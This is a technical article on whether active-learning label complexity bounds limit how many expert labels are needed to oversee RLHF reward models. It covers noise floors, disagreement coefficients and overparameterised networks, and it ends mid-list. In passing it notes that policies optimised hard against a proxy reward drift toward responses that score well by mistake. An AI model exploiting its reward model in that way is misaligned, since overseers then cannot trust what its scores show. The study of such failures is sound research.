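# Do classical label complexity bounds limit expert oversight of deep reward models?

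## Reward models, expert labels and what label complexity measures

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's responses. Developers train it on human judgements of which responses are better, then use its scores to train a second model, usually a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When the responses are hard to assess, the judgements have to come from experts, who are few and expensive.

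When labels are scarce, an active learning algorithm chooses which examples a human labels, and theorists have proved how many labels this saves in a range of settings. Most of their theorems concern simple families of functions and examples drawn from one fixed source. A reward model, however, is a large network, and the responses it scores come from a model that changes during training. Whether the theorems limit what a small group of experts can oversee therefore depends on exactly what they measure and the assumptions they rest on.

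### From expert judgement to trained policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model until it can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference labels, meaning judgements of which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and train the reward model on them. Finally, they sample new responses from the language model, which researchers call the policy in this step, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

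The usual bridge from preference labels to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes as the most common assumption in reward modelling. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ it sets

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

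where $r$ is the reward and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. Equal rewards give a coin flip. A reward difference of 1 gives a 73% preference for the better response, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only differences count: adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing.

Training then means choosing the network's weights to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. In the notation of *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), the developer minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over all labelled pairs, where $y^+$ is the preferred response. A pair that the network ranks correctly by a margin of 3 has a loss of about 0.05, while a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin has a loss of about 3.05. Some labels therefore change the network far more than others, which gives reason to hope that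 choosing labels well will greatly reduce the number needed.

The learned reward also depends on who provides the labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not yield a neutral "human preference", because the fitted score reflects an aggregation rule that comes from the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function. A reward model fitted to crowd labels and one fitted to specialist labels may therefore estimate different things, so a label count is meaningful only if the source of the labels is stated.

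*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the policy step as a balance between the expected reward and the policy's distance from its starting point. Developers limit this distance because the reward model is, as Lambert puts it, at best a proxy for the real objective, and optimising hard against a proxy eventually goes wrong. Training pushes the policy toward whatever scores well, including responses that score well by mistake. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, still needs preference pairs but trains the policy on them directly, without an explicit reward model.

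Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, uses the image collection ImageNet as the standard example of how much work labelling takes. Labelling its roughly 15 million images took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years. Those annotators were online workers naming what they saw in a picture. Zhu doubts that many real applications can sustain such an effort, especially in fields like medicine and robotics, where one label may require expert time, special equipment or a physical experiment. Checking a long proof or treatment plan written by a language model also takes expert time.

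### The quantities in a label complexity theorem

Most of the theory concerns classification. A reward model can be treated as a classifier whose examples are pairs of responses. The label for each pair is the response the expert prefers, and the reward model's prediction is the one it scores higher.

The hypothesis class is the set of functions the learner can choose from. For a network with a fixed architecture, it contains every function the network's weights can produce. The usual measure of its richness is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the largest number $d$ of examples that functions in the class can label in all $2^d$ possible ways. Cut-offs on a line, which accept everything above a point and reject everything below, have VC dimension 1, because no cut-off accepts the lower of two points and rejects the higher. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2.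 Linear rules through the origin in $n$ dimensions have VC dimension $n$.

Every function in the class has an error rate, the probability that it mislabels a randomly drawn example. The lowest error rate in the class is the noise floor, $\nu$. It can exceed zero because the labels are noisy. If experts split 73 to 27 on a pair, any fixed prediction for that pair is wrong at least 27% of the time. It can also exceed zero because no function in the class fits the experts' judgements, even when those judgements are consistent. The learner's error rate minus the noise floor is its excess error, $\varepsilon$, the part that more labels can reduce.

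Passive learning, which uses labels on randomly drawn examples, is the baseline for every claimed saving in labels. Label complexity is the number of labels a learner must request to bring its excess error down to $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ allows for an unlucky draw. The savings factor is the passive label complexity divided by the active label complexity at the same error. A savings factor is nearly meaningless without an error level, since the ratio can change by orders of magnitude as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

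*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) gives two classical results for passive learning from noise-free labels. Any function in the class that agrees with $m$ random labels has an error rate of at most the order of $(d\log(m/d) + \log(1/\delta))/m$, and no learning rule can guarantee an error rate below the order of $(d + \log(1/\delta))/m$ on every distribution of examples. Passive learning therefore takes roughly $d/\varepsilon$ labels, so learning a linear rule over 1,000 features to 1% error takes on the order of 100,000 labels.

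With noisy labels one more number matters: how many examples are near coin flips. Write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that an expert gives example $x$ the label "first response better". The low-noise exponent $\alpha$ enters through the condition

$$P\big(|\eta(x) - \tfrac12| \le t\big) \le C\,t^{\alpha} \quad \text{for all } t > 0,$$

with $C$ a constant. At $\alpha = 0$ the condition restricts nothing. At $\alpha = 1$, halving the width of the band around the coin flip halves the share of examples allowed inside it, and at $\alpha = 2$ it cuts that share to a quarter. Under the Bradley-Terry model $\eta$ lies within 0.05 of one half when the two rewards differ by less than about 0.2, so $\alpha$ describes how rare near-ties are among the pairs. Statisticians know this as the Tsybakov noise condition, and they parametrise it in several ways. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis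 of Active Learning*, write the exponent as $a/(1-a)$ with $a$ between 0 and 1, so that their $a = 1/2$ is $\alpha = 1$.

### Ten labels or a thousand

The standard example of what active learning can do is the search for a cut-off. Suppose responses have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an expert accepts every response above some unknown cut-off and rejects the rest. The task is to find the cut-off to within 0.001.

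An active learner can use binary search. It first sends the expert a response with a score of 0.5. If she rejects it, the cut-off is higher, so the learner next sends one with a score of 0.75. If she accepts it, the learner next sends one with a score of 0.25. Each label halves the interval that can contain the cut-off, so after ten labels the interval is 1/1024 wide, just under 0.001.

A passive learner needs random responses to land near the cut-off. The chance that none of $n$ random responses falls in the strip of width 0.001 directly above the cut-off is $(1 - 0.001)^n$, which is about 37% for 1,000 labels and 5% for 3,000. A passive learner therefore needs on the order of 1,000 labels, and nearer 3,000 to be reasonably sure. At twenty minutes of expert time per label, ten labels take an afternoon and a thousand take about two months.

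| Target error | Labels by binary search | Random labels (order of magnitude) | Savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 100 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 14 | 10,000 | about 700 |

The comparison is generally between $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and $1/\varepsilon$, which the literature calls an exponential speedup. At a target error of 10%, this speedup saves hardly any labels.

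This result requires two conditions, one of which is that the labels are free of noise. If the expert gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the chance that all ten answers are right is $0.9^{10}$, about 35%. One wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the line, and every later label goes there too. A few wrong answers scattered among a thousand random labels would shift the estimate only slightly.

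The model class must also be correct, which here means that the expert's judgements follow a single cut-off. Suppose instead that she accepts every response scoring above 0.05 except those between 0.45 and 0.55, which share a defect that the score doesn't reflect. The best single cut-off is 0.05, with an error of 10%. Binary search starts at 0.5, where she rejects the response, so it tries only higher scores after that and settles at 0.55. That cut-off wrongly rejects everything between 0.05 and 0.45, an error of 40%. All ten labels are consistent with a cut-off at 0.55, so the mistake goes unnoticed, whereas random labels would soon have included responses below 0.45 that she accepts.

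### Requesting only the labels in dispute

Binary search needs examples that can be ordered along a line, and most hypothesis classes provide no such ordering. The simplest method that works for any class is CAL, named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, who published it in 1994. Its one principle, in Hanneke's words, is to "never request a label that can be deduced from information already obtained".

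1. Start with the entire hypothesis class as the set of candidates. Theorists call this set the version space.
2. Draw an unlabelled example at random.
3. If all remaining candidates give it the same label, skip it. The expert's answer would add nothing.
4. If two candidates disagree about it, request the label and delete every candidate that gets it wrong.
5. Repeat until the label budget runs out, then return any remaining candidate.

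On the cut-off problem, the version space is always the gap between the highest rejected score and the lowest accepted score. The $i$-th example falls into that gap with a probability of about $2/i$, and CAL requests a label only when it does. Summing over 3,000 examples gives about 16 requests. Although CAL requests slightly more labels than binary search, because it takes disputed examples as they arrive instead of looking for the middle one, it ends with exactly the version space that all 3,000 labels would have left. CAL still needs the other examples, but the theory does not count them because they go unlabelled.

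How well CAL does on another problem depends on how fast the disputed region shrinks. The disagreement coefficient measures this. Take all functions in the class that differ from the best function $h^*$ on at most a share $r$ of examples, and call this set $B(h^*, r)$. Let $\mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*, r))$ be the examples on which at least two of those functions disagree. Then, in the form that *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) gives,

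$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \sup_{r > \varepsilon} \frac{P\big(\mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*, r))\big)}{r}.$$

Langford and Schapire (2015), in *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning*, give the intuition that a problem is easy when good classifiers disagree on only a small fraction of the examples. Suppose the classifiers are cut-offs on evenly spread scores. Those that differ from the best cut-off on at most a fraction $r$ of examples lie within $r$ of it on either side. They disagree only on a region of width $2r$, so the disagreement coefficient $\theta$, which is that width divided by $r$, equals 2 at every error level.

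A rough calculation shows how $\theta$ affects the number of labels needed. After $m$ examples, the surviving candidates have error rates of about $d/m$, so they disagree on at most a share $\theta d/m$ of the next examples. Adding this up until the error reaches $\varepsilon$ gives about $\theta\, d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ label requests, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Passive learning needs about $d/\varepsilon$ labels, so active learning needs far fewer when $\theta$ is 2.

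Intervals on a line are the opposite case. If the expert accepts almost nothing, the best interval is nearly empty. The functions within $r$ of it then include every interval shorter than about $r$, anywhere on the line, so at every point some of these functions disagree. The disagreement coefficient is about $1/\varepsilon$, or 1,000 at an error of 0.001, and CAL saves almost no labels. Yet the class is only slightly richer than the class of cut-offs, with a VC dimension of 2 instead of 1.

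CAL in this plain form is also as fragile as binary search, because a single wrong label permanently removes the best function. Noise-tolerant versions keep every function whose error on the labels so far is within some margin of the lowest. Langford and Schapire build their algorithm, Active Cover, on this idea. Earlier practical methods requested a label for nearly every disputed example, whereas Active Cover computes a probability of requesting one for each. The leading term in its bound on the number of requests after $n$ examples is $4\theta e n$, where $e$ is the share of examples that are disputed and that the best function gets wrong. With $\theta = 2$, $e = 1\%$ and $n = 100{,}000$, this term comes to 8,000 labels. It grows in proportion to $n$, so noise reduces the logarithmic savings. Large networks pose a different difficulty for every method in this family, because a class with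 more parameters than labels nearly always contains surviving functions that disagree about the next example.

### What a bound can rule out

Only lower bounds on label complexity can limit oversight. An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm reaches error $\varepsilon$ with at most a certain number of labels on every problem in a stated family. A lower bound shows that, for any algorithm, the family contains at least one problem on which it must request at least a certain number of labels. Hanneke and Yang combine the two ideas in the minimax label complexity, the smallest number of labels with which some algorithm succeeds on every problem in the family. The families they study range from noise-free problems to all distributions whose noise floor is below a given $\nu$.

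The savings factor is a ratio, so capping it requires both a lower bound for active learning and an upper bound for passive learning. A weak upper bound for active learning doesn't cap the savings, because the weakness may come from the available algorithms and proofs. For example, the best general upper bounds under Tsybakov noise were once no better than passive learning for hard classes such as intervals. Hanneke and Yang then found an algorithm that improves on passive learning, in its dependence on $\varepsilon$, for every class of finite VC dimension, at all but the extreme values of the noise parameter. For noise in general, Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* has since removed the disagreement coefficient from the leading term of the bound.

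Lower bounds are harder to avoid, but they concern the worst problem in a family, so they depend heavily on which family is chosen. For intervals with noise-free labels, Hanneke and Yang prove that active learning needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels, the same order as passive learning. The worst case is a very narrow interval that could be anywhere. To be sure of finding an interval of width 0.002, an expert has to check about 500 places, whatever order she checks them in.

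If the interval is known to be at least 0.1 wide, nine labels at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 are certain to hit it. Two binary searches of eight labels each then locate its ends closely enough for a total error of 0.001. This takes 25 labels, compared with something on the order of 1,000 when examples are chosen at random. Hanneke and Yang measure this difference with the star number, which is the size of the largest set of examples for which one can start from some function in the class and, by moving to another function in the class, switch the label of any single example without changing the others. The star number is 2 for cut-offs, infinite for unrestricted intervals, and between 20 and 22 for intervals at least 0.1 wide.

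So a lower bound for all intervals is true, but it doesn't constrain someone who knows that the interval is wide. A lower bound for all functions that this network can represent may also be irrelevant if experts' judgements follow a subset of those functions that is easier to learn. But the narrow interval does have a counterpart in oversight. If a policy misbehaves in 0.2% of its responses, and nothing marks those responses out in advance, finding them is like finding the narrow interval, and experts cannot avoid checking several hundred responses by choosing which ones to label.

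Both kinds of bound rest on assumptions, and at least five of them fit reward models poorly. First, the best-known savings need labels with little or no noise, but experts comparing two decent answers often disagree. Second, they need a class of modest size. Zhu observes that exponential gains typically appear only for relatively simple classes, such as linear classifiers, and under favourable noise. Hanneke (2011) had already noted in *Rates of convergence in active learning* that the guarantees of the time covered only a fixed class of limited expressiveness. Third, the bounds take the representation of each example as given, whereas a deep network learns its features from the same labels. Fourth, the theorems mostly concern labels that assign a category to a single example, whereas a preference label compares two. Fifth, they assume that examples keep coming from the same distribution,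 but in RLHF the policy generates the examples, and every round of training changes which responses it produces.

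## The limit that label noise sets

Experts often disagree about which of two responses is better, and this noise alone sets a lower bound on the number of labels an active learner needs in the worst case. The bound has the form $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\nu$ is the noise floor and $\varepsilon$ is the excess error. It applies to every algorithm, and the proof needs only two functions and a slightly biased coin.

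### Two functions and a biased coin

Suppose experts compare pairs of responses, and on most pairs they all choose the same response. On the remaining pairs, a share $2\nu$ of the total, each expert's choice is close to a coin flip. These might be pairs in which a short response is paired with a longer one of equal substance. The experts slightly prefer one length, so an expert picks the shorter response with probability either $\tfrac12+\gamma$ on all these pairs or $\tfrac12-\gamma$ on all of them. The learner doesn't know which.

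Only two functions in the hypothesis class matter here. Both match the experts on the clear pairs, but on the near-ties one always picks the short answer and the other always picks the long one. If the experts lean towards short answers, the first function is wrong on a share $2\nu(\tfrac12-\gamma)$ of all pairs, which is just under $\nu$, and the second is wrong on $2\nu(\tfrac12+\gamma)$. These error rates differ by $4\nu\gamma$, so a learner that picks the wrong function misses its target whenever $4\nu\gamma$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. The hardest case has a bias only just large enough to matter, $\gamma = \varepsilon/(4\nu)$.

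To find out which way the experts lean, the learner has to count their answers. After $n$ answers on near-ties, the favoured option leads by about $2\gamma n$ on average, while chance moves the lead up or down by about $\sqrt n$. For the leader to be the right one 95% of the time, $2\gamma\sqrt n$ must reach about 1.64, which gives

$$n \approx \frac{0.68}{\gamma^2} \approx 11\,\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

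With a noise floor of 0.2 and a target excess error of 0.02, near-ties make up 40% of the pairs. Experts split 52.5 to 47.5 on them, and the learner needs about 1,080 answers to tell which way they lean. Choosing the pairs cleverly doesn't help, because answers on clear pairs are the same whichever way the experts lean, and every near-tie has the same split. No rule beats going with the majority, although a learner that stops as soon as one side is far enough ahead can reduce the average number of answers by a constant factor.

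A passive learner needs the same 1,080 answers on near-ties, but only 40% of its random labels fall there, so it needs about 2,700 labels. The savings factor is $1/(2\nu)$, or 2.5. Halving the target error quadruples both counts, so the factor stays at 2.5. In the search for a noise-free cut-off, by contrast, it grew from 2.5 to about 700 as the target error shrank.

The argument does not apply to coarse targets, because $\gamma$ cannot exceed one half, which limits $\varepsilon$ to at most $2\nu$. When the noise is small compared with the error the developer will accept, the exponential speedup is still possible. For cut-offs, one early noise-tolerant algorithm needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels as long as $\varepsilon$ is above $16\nu$. At a noise floor of 0.2, this would require an excess error above 3.2, which is impossible.

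### What a better network changes

The derivation does not depend on how the functions work internally. It requires the class to contain one function that picks short answers on the near-ties and another that picks long ones, and any network flexible enough to serve as a reward model can represent both. A larger network does not need fewer expert labels, because its size adds no information about what the experts prefer. Pretraining can help only if the text contains evidence about these particular experts' preferences, which would make one of the two cases less likely from the start.

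The bound also counts only verdicts on pairs. An expert who writes "take the shorter one if the substance is equal" settles the question in one sentence. Label complexity does not cover such instructions, and they may be the easiest way around the limit where experts can put their preferences into words.

Architecture does affect the size of $\nu$, because the noise floor includes model misfit. Suppose the experts are perfectly consistent and, on near-ties, choose the answer with the accurate citation. For a reward model that cannot check citations, short answers win 52.5% of the time, with no pattern the model can use. The labels are effectively random for this model, and training it takes as many of them as before. Asking the same expert again would add nothing, because the answer would be the same. A model that could check citations would have a lower noise floor and so a weaker bound.

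Richer classes need more labels. Divide the near-ties into $d$ groups, each with its own hidden lean, and let the class contain a function for every combination of leans. Set the bias to $\gamma = \varepsilon/\nu$, so that a learner that is wrong about a quarter of the groups already has an excess error of $\varepsilon$. Each group then needs on the order of $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, and answers about one group reveal nothing about the others. The total is

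$$\text{labels} \gtrsim d\,\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Kääriäinen introduced this technique in 2006, and Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford refined it in 2009. Hanneke and Yang derive most of their lower bounds for noisy labels from this line of work, sometimes adding a technique that uses the structure of the class.

### An algorithm that reaches the limit

For almost twenty years no general algorithm provably reached this limit. In 2006, Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford published A² (short for "agnostic active"), the first general algorithm for noisy labels. According to *Activized Learning* (2011), Hanneke's study of how to turn passive algorithms into active ones, the bounds for A² improved on the known results for passive learning "in many cases". They did not always improve because the leading term had an extra factor, typically the disagreement coefficient $\theta$, which makes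 the bound roughly $\theta d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$.

The passive baseline at a given noise floor is the subject of *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026). After $n$ random labels the best guaranteed excess error is of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}} + \frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Ignoring the confidence term, the passive bound is about $d\nu/\varepsilon^2 + d/\varepsilon$ labels. Comparing the leading terms gives a savings factor of $1/(\theta\nu)$ for the older active bounds. With $\nu = 0.2$ and $\theta = 2$, the factor is 2.5. With the same $\nu$ and $\theta = 10$, the active bound is twice the passive one, so it guarantees no savings.

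In 2025 Hanneke proved that the extra factor is unnecessary. For every hypothesis class, the optimal leading term is of the order $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\nu$ is the error rate of the best function in the class. This matches the lower bound and is smaller than the passive label count by a factor of order $1/\nu$.

The noise floor affects how many labels can be saved because it bounds how often good functions can disagree. Two functions with error rates close to $\nu$ disagree on at most about $2\nu$ of the examples, since one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. Labels for those examples are enough to decide between them. But different pairs of good functions may disagree on different examples, and $\theta$ measures how much this increases the number of labels needed.

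Hanneke's algorithm gets around it by isolating the noisy examples. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) applies a similar idea to passive learning. Its algorithm searches for pairs of functions that have nearly the same error rate but disagree on many examples. Where they disagree, each function must be right about half the time, so the labels there are close to coin flips. The algorithm sets this region aside, then searches inside it with a stricter test for an even noisier part. A few such rounds sort the examples into layers of increasing noise, which the algorithm treats separately.

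The leading term is the one that dominates as $\varepsilon$ shrinks while $\nu$ stays fixed. Other terms must be added to it because the problems with a noise floor of at most $\nu$ include the noise-free ones. The noise-free part is only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for cut-offs, but it is of the order $1/\varepsilon$ for unrestricted intervals. The table shows the saving at an excess error of 0.01 when this part is included and all constants are set to 1. The noise-free part is $d\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ for the easy class and $d/\varepsilon$ for the hard class, which is as many labels as passive learning needs without noise.

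| Noise floor $\nu$ | Passive labels, in multiples of $d$ | Savings factor, easy class | Savings factor, hard class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,100 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 19 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 26 | 2 |

In the hard class, the noise-free part is larger than the leading term whenever $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\nu^2$. This covers any target above 0.04 at a noise floor of 0.2, and any target above 0.0025 at a noise floor of 0.05. Cleaner labels still reduce the number of labels needed in this class, from about 500 per dimension at $\nu = 0.2$ to 125 at $\nu = 0.05$. But they reduce the number needed for passive learning in about the same proportion, so the savings factor hardly changes. A forecast that better experts will make selective review several times more efficient therefore depends on the class being easy.

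### From agreement rates to a noise floor

Developers rarely know $\nu$, but they can measure how often two annotators agree. Let $q$ be the probability that an annotator gives the minority answer on a particular pair of responses. Two independent annotators then agree with probability $1 - 2q(1-q)$. The label noise contributes the average of $q$ to the noise floor, while the agreement rate $A$ fixes only the average of $q(1-q)$. Different mixtures of clear and unclear pairs can produce the same agreement rate, and the noise floor lies in the range

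$$\frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2} \;\le\; \nu \;\le\; 1-A.$$

For a given agreement rate, $\nu$ is lowest when every pair is equally noisy. It is highest when some pairs are exact ties and everyone agrees on the rest. At 73% agreement, the first case has $q = 0.16$ on every pair, so $\nu = 0.16$. In the second, 54% of pairs are exact ties, so $\nu = 0.27$.

| Agreement between two annotators | Noise floor $\nu$ | $1/\nu$ |
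|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.28 to 0.40 | 2.5 to 3.6 |
| 73% | 0.16 to 0.27 | 3.7 to 6.2 |
| 80% | 0.11 to 0.20 | 5 to 9 |
| 90% | 0.05 to 0.10 | 10 to 19 |
| 95% | 0.03 to 0.05 | 20 to 39 |

The last column gives the savings factor up to a constant, which is not negligible. In the two-function example, the factor was $1/(2\nu)$, half of what the table shows. At 73% agreement, a developer should therefore expect a guaranteed savings factor between 2 and 6. Raising agreement to 90% roughly triples it, provided the class is easy enough for the leading term to dominate.

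If experts split 73 to 27 on a pair, two of them chosen at random agree on it only 61% of the time. Labels are therefore noisier when 27% of annotators dissent from the majority than when two annotators disagree 27% of the time.

Careful labelling helps an active learner more than a passive one. Halving the noise floor halves the leading term of the label complexity bound for passive learning, but cuts it to a quarter for active learning. Suppose that checking sources and working through each step lowers an expert's noise floor from 0.2 to 0.1 but takes her three times as long. Her total hours rise by half if the responses are chosen at random, but fall by a quarter if the learner selects them and the leading term dominates. A developer who has experts check a few selected responses should therefore give them more time per response than one who has them check a random sample.

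There are three reasons to treat the conversion with caution. First, it leaves out misfit, so the true noise floor of a reward model is higher than the agreement rate implies. Second, it assumes that every label comes from an annotator picked at random. If one specialist labels everything, the relevant figure is how often she gives the same label when she sees a pair again, which may be much higher than the agreement between annotators. Third, agreement can rise without the labels improving. If every expert follows a rubric that favors the longer answer, agreement will be excellent and $\nu$ will be low, but the reward model will learn the rubric's mistake from very few labels.

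### When experts can save far more

The $1/\nu$ limit applies to worst-case guarantees, and many problems with the same noise floor are much easier than the worst case. Both extreme populations behind the 73% range are easy.

If every pair is equally noisy, with 16% of experts giving the minority answer, then no pair is close to a coin flip. In the earlier search for a cut-off to within 0.001, we can then ask eleven experts at each of the ten steps instead of one. The majority of eleven is wrong less than 0.4% of the time, so all ten steps are correct with a probability of about 96%. This takes 110 answers, while random labelling needed about 3,000 even when the experts made no mistakes. The savings factor is therefore above 27, compared with a $1/\nu$ of 6.2.

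Exact ties lead to a similar result for a different reason. Choosing either side of an exact tie adds no excess error, since neither side is better. All of the excess error comes from pairs on which the experts are unanimous, and one label is enough for each of those. The learner only has to detect the ties and stop asking about them. To do this, Hanneke and Yang's algorithm queries repeatedly to find the majority answer, estimates how much the answers vary, and limits the labels it uses on the most variable examples.

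The hard problems have leans of about $\varepsilon/(4\nu)$, which are slow to detect and add up to a real error over many pairs. These leans hardly change the agreement rate. Two experts who each lean 52.5 to 47.5 agree 50.1% of the time, against 50% for exact ties. If the reward model only ranks finished answers, picking the less popular side of a near-tie does little harm. But if it is used to train a policy, the small error has the same sign on 40% of the pairs, and training may push the policy steadily in the wrong direction.

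The low-noise exponent $\alpha$ makes the difference between easy and hard problems precise. Under exponent $\alpha$, the examples on which experts lean by at most $t$ make up a share of at most about $t^\alpha$. In the cut-off problem, the near-ties sit next to the cut-off, so the experts lean by about $u^{1/\alpha}$ at a distance $u$ from it.

1. Placing the cut-off too far out by $u$ misjudges a share $u$ of the examples, at a cost of about $u^{1/\alpha}$ each. The excess error is $u^{(1+\alpha)/\alpha}$, so reaching $\varepsilon$ requires $u = \varepsilon^{\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$.
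2. Finding out which side of the cut-off an example at that distance falls on takes about $1/u^{2/\alpha}$ labels, which equals $\varepsilon^{-2/(1+\alpha)}$.
3. Solving for the error after $N$ chosen labels gives $\varepsilon \approx N^{-(\alpha+1)/2}$.
4. Random labels fall within $u$ of the cut-off only a share $u$ of the time, so passive learning needs $1/u$ times as many, and its error shrinks only as $N^{-(\alpha+1)/(\alpha+2)}$.

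Step 3 uses the classical rate for active learning when near-ties are rare and the class is easy. The table gives the resulting label counts for an excess error of 0.01, again with constants set to 1.

| Low-noise exponent $\alpha$ | Active labels | Passive labels | Savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 22 | 460 | 22 |
| 4 | 6 | 250 | 40 |

At $\alpha = 0$ the rates are identical, and the only saving left is a constant factor of about $1/\nu$, which the table omits. At higher $\alpha$, the saving grows without limit as the target error shrinks. Hanneke (2011) gave noise conditions under which active learning is much faster than passive learning. Near-ties are also harmless if the reward model may abstain on them. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, show that abstention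 restores exponential savings.

The passive column of the table agrees with the general rate for a class of VC dimension $d$, which Hanneke, Wang and Xu write as an excess error of $(d/n)^{1/(2-a)}$ with $a = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$. Before their paper, the best upper and lower bounds on this rate differed by a logarithmic factor. At $\alpha = 1$ and an excess error of 0.01, that factor is about 3.3 with constants set to 1. This is nearly as large as the smallest saving implied by 73% agreement, and it means a claimed savings factor of 3 could have come entirely from a loose passive bound.

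The new proof closes the gap only in theory. Its algorithm needs the noise parameters in advance, and at $\alpha = 1$ the proof covers only samples larger than about $10^{26}$ times $d$, up to a constant. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a method that adapts to unknown noise can do as well. Simply picking the function that makes the fewest mistakes on the labelled sample still comes within the logarithmic factor.

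The large savings at high $\alpha$ also require an easy hypothesis class. Learning unrestricted intervals takes about $1/\varepsilon$ labels even without noise, and noise-free problems satisfy the low-noise condition at every exponent. No active learner can therefore guarantee success with the 22 labels in the table for intervals at $\alpha = 2$. It needs at least on the order of 100, which reduces the savings factor from 22 to less than 5. The same problem arises whenever $\alpha$ exceeds 1, because the rate in step 3 then falls below $1/\varepsilon$.

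Hanneke and Yang find the same division for hypothesis classes in general. When near-ties are common, all classes with the same VC dimension need the same number of labels, up to logarithmic factors. When near-ties are rare, the star number distinguishes classes that allow large label savings from those that don't. If experts are consistent, the number of labels that can be saved in training a reward model therefore depends mainly on its hypothesis class, which is very large for a deep network.

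## What happens to the bounds when the model has more parameters than labels

A reward model with 9 billion weights and 20,000 expert labels has 450,000 weights for every label. At that ratio, the classical upper bounds on label complexity guarantee nothing for either active or passive learning. The worst-case lower bounds still hold, but they rule out less than they seem to.

### Networks that can fit any labels

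Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, studied networks of ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. Let $d(W,L)$ be the largest VC dimension that such a network can have with $W$ weights in $L$ layers. They proved that

$$c\,WL\log(W/L) \;\le\; d(W,L) \;\le\; C\,WL\log W$$

for constants $c$ and $C$. The capacity therefore grows a little faster than the number of weights, and it also grows with depth.

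The proof of the lower bound stores labels inside the weights. Take $n$ weights with $m$ binary digits each, and let digit $i$ of weight $j$ be the label of example $(j,i)$. The first layer picks out the weight and the later layers read off the digit. With 1,000 weights of 20 digits each, the formulas in the proof give a network of 1,642 parameters in 103 layers. With different weights, this network can reproduce every possible labelling of 20,000 particular examples.

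For passive learning, the classical upper bound on the error rate is roughly the VC dimension divided by the number of labels. If a reward model's VC dimension is 9 billion, 20,000 labels give a bound of 450,000, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The 9 billion figure is rough, since a particular architecture may well have less capacity than the maximum for its size, and language models contain operations other than ReLU units. But the bound would be informative only if the VC dimension were below 20,000, so the figure would have to be too high by a factor of more than 450,000.

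### Selection when every example is in dispute

CAL, which requests a label only when the surviving candidates disagree, saves no labels when the model can fit every possible labelling. Suppose a network can fit all 16 possible labellings of four pairs of responses. After the expert has labelled three pairs, two labellings are left, and they differ on the fourth pair, so CAL has to request that label too.

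The same happens with a pool of a million distinct pairs if the network can fit any labelling of them. CAL draws pairs at random, and the labellings consistent with the labels so far disagree on every new pair, so it uses its 20,000 labels on the first 20,000 pairs it draws. Those pairs are a random sample, so the savings factor is exactly 1. A cleverer rule based on the consistent labellings would do no better, because every unlabelled pair splits them exactly in half.

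For any given pair, some function flips it while differing from the best function on at most a share $r$ of the examples. The disputed region is therefore the whole pool, and the disagreement coefficient $\theta(\varepsilon)$ is about $1/\varepsilon$. The bound of $\theta d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels then becomes $(d/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is no better than passive learning. Tolerating noise makes this worse because even more functions survive. In the earlier Active Cover example with 100,000 examples, raising $\theta$ from 2 to 100 raises the leading term from 8,000 requests to 400,000, four times the number of examples.

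These calculations allow for every function the network can represent, including ones that store labels in the digits of a weight. Gradient descent is very unlikely to produce such a function. A useful guarantee for a large network has to use some fact about the function that training finds, as neural tangent kernel guarantees do, or about the judgements the network is fitting, as guarantees that assume smoothness do.

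### Lower bounds carry over and upper bounds do not

Suppose a small class of functions is contained in a larger one, as linear rules are contained in the functions of a network. Any algorithm that succeeds on the larger class with a given number of labels also succeeds on the smaller class, for two reasons:

1. The larger class has a best function at least as good as the smaller one's. So if the noise floor of a problem is at most $\nu$ for the smaller class, it is at most $\nu$ for the larger class too, and the algorithm's guarantee covers the problem.
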